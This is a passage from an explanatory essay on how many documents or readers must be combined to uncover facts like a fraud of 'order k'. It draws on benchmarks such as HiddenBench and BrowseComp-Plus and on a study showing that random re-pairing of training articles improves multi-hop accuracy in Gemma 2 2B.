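The number of rounds depends heavily on k, so it would help to know which values are common. Most of the experiments above use small values chosen by their designers. A pair of contradictory figures has order 2, three agents' observations are enough in the stories about moved objects, and 58 of the 65 HiddenBench tasks divide the evidence among four agents, while the other seven divide it among three.

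Even a task that needs only a few facts can break into smaller parts. In the emergency task, the facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel. All four are needed to be sure of North Hill, but a reader with only one pair could still rule out one option, and someone who merged the two readers' reports would have the answer. The four facts can therefore be split between two readers without harm, as long as each pair stays together.

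For similar reasons, a question can need many more documents than a reader must see at once. Zhang and colleagues also used BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose questions require several documents, and supplied 1,000 documents with each question, or 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 couldn't take in that much text, but with programs that called a smaller model it answered 91.3% of 150 questions correctly. This cost an average of $0.99 per question, while having the smaller model read everything once would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. The system evidently found the documents it needed without reading all 1,000.

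It could do so because the question provides a starting point. A name in the question leads to one document, which supplies a name for the next search, and the system only has to carry a short note from each step to the next. The investigator of the Norvale fraud has no such question. If someone asked whether Norvale's director was really in Hamburg on 14 May, the case would be easy, because a search system would look up the director and then the director's travel.

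Benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how often frauds of order 4 or 5 occur. Records of past investigations would be better, but they probably undercount higher-order frauds, because a fraud enters the records only after someone has put the evidence together, which becomes less likely with each additional document needed.

### Reshuffling with language models

The reading experiments above don't repeatedly reshuffle documents at random among readers, so we can't tell from them how much a second or a tenth split would add. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested repeated random grouping in a different setting, language model training.

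Prato and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia articles and then asked them questions that require facts from more than one article, without letting them look anything up. During training, the models saw the articles singly or in groups. The researchers either drew new groups at random for each pass through the articles or kept the original ones. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on two sets of questions.

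| Training method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| One article at a time | 58.6% | 69.8% |
| Fixed pairs of articles | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Fixed pairs, order within each pair reshuffled | 61.2% | 73.2% |
| New random pairs in every pass | 63.7% | 75.1% |

Fixed pairs were no better than single articles, while new pairs in every pass improved accuracy by about five percentage points. The co-location formula suggests one reason. Each question had its own short list of articles, from which the pairs were drawn. In a list of ten, any two given articles are paired with probability 1/9. With fixed pairs, two articles that a question needs would therefore never be paired in eight cases out of nine, while new pairs give them another chance in every pass.

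Pairing different articles can't explain the whole gain, because changing only the order within fixed pairs produced about half of it on HotpotQA and more than half on the other set. Variety seems to help the model learn the individual articles. Reading them together still mattered, since most of the benefit disappeared when Prato and colleagues prevented the model from relating the text of one article to that of the other. But a model in training keeps something from every pass and can later combine two articles it never saw side by side, whereas the investigator's readers start each round with no memory of the last unless someone passes on their summaries.
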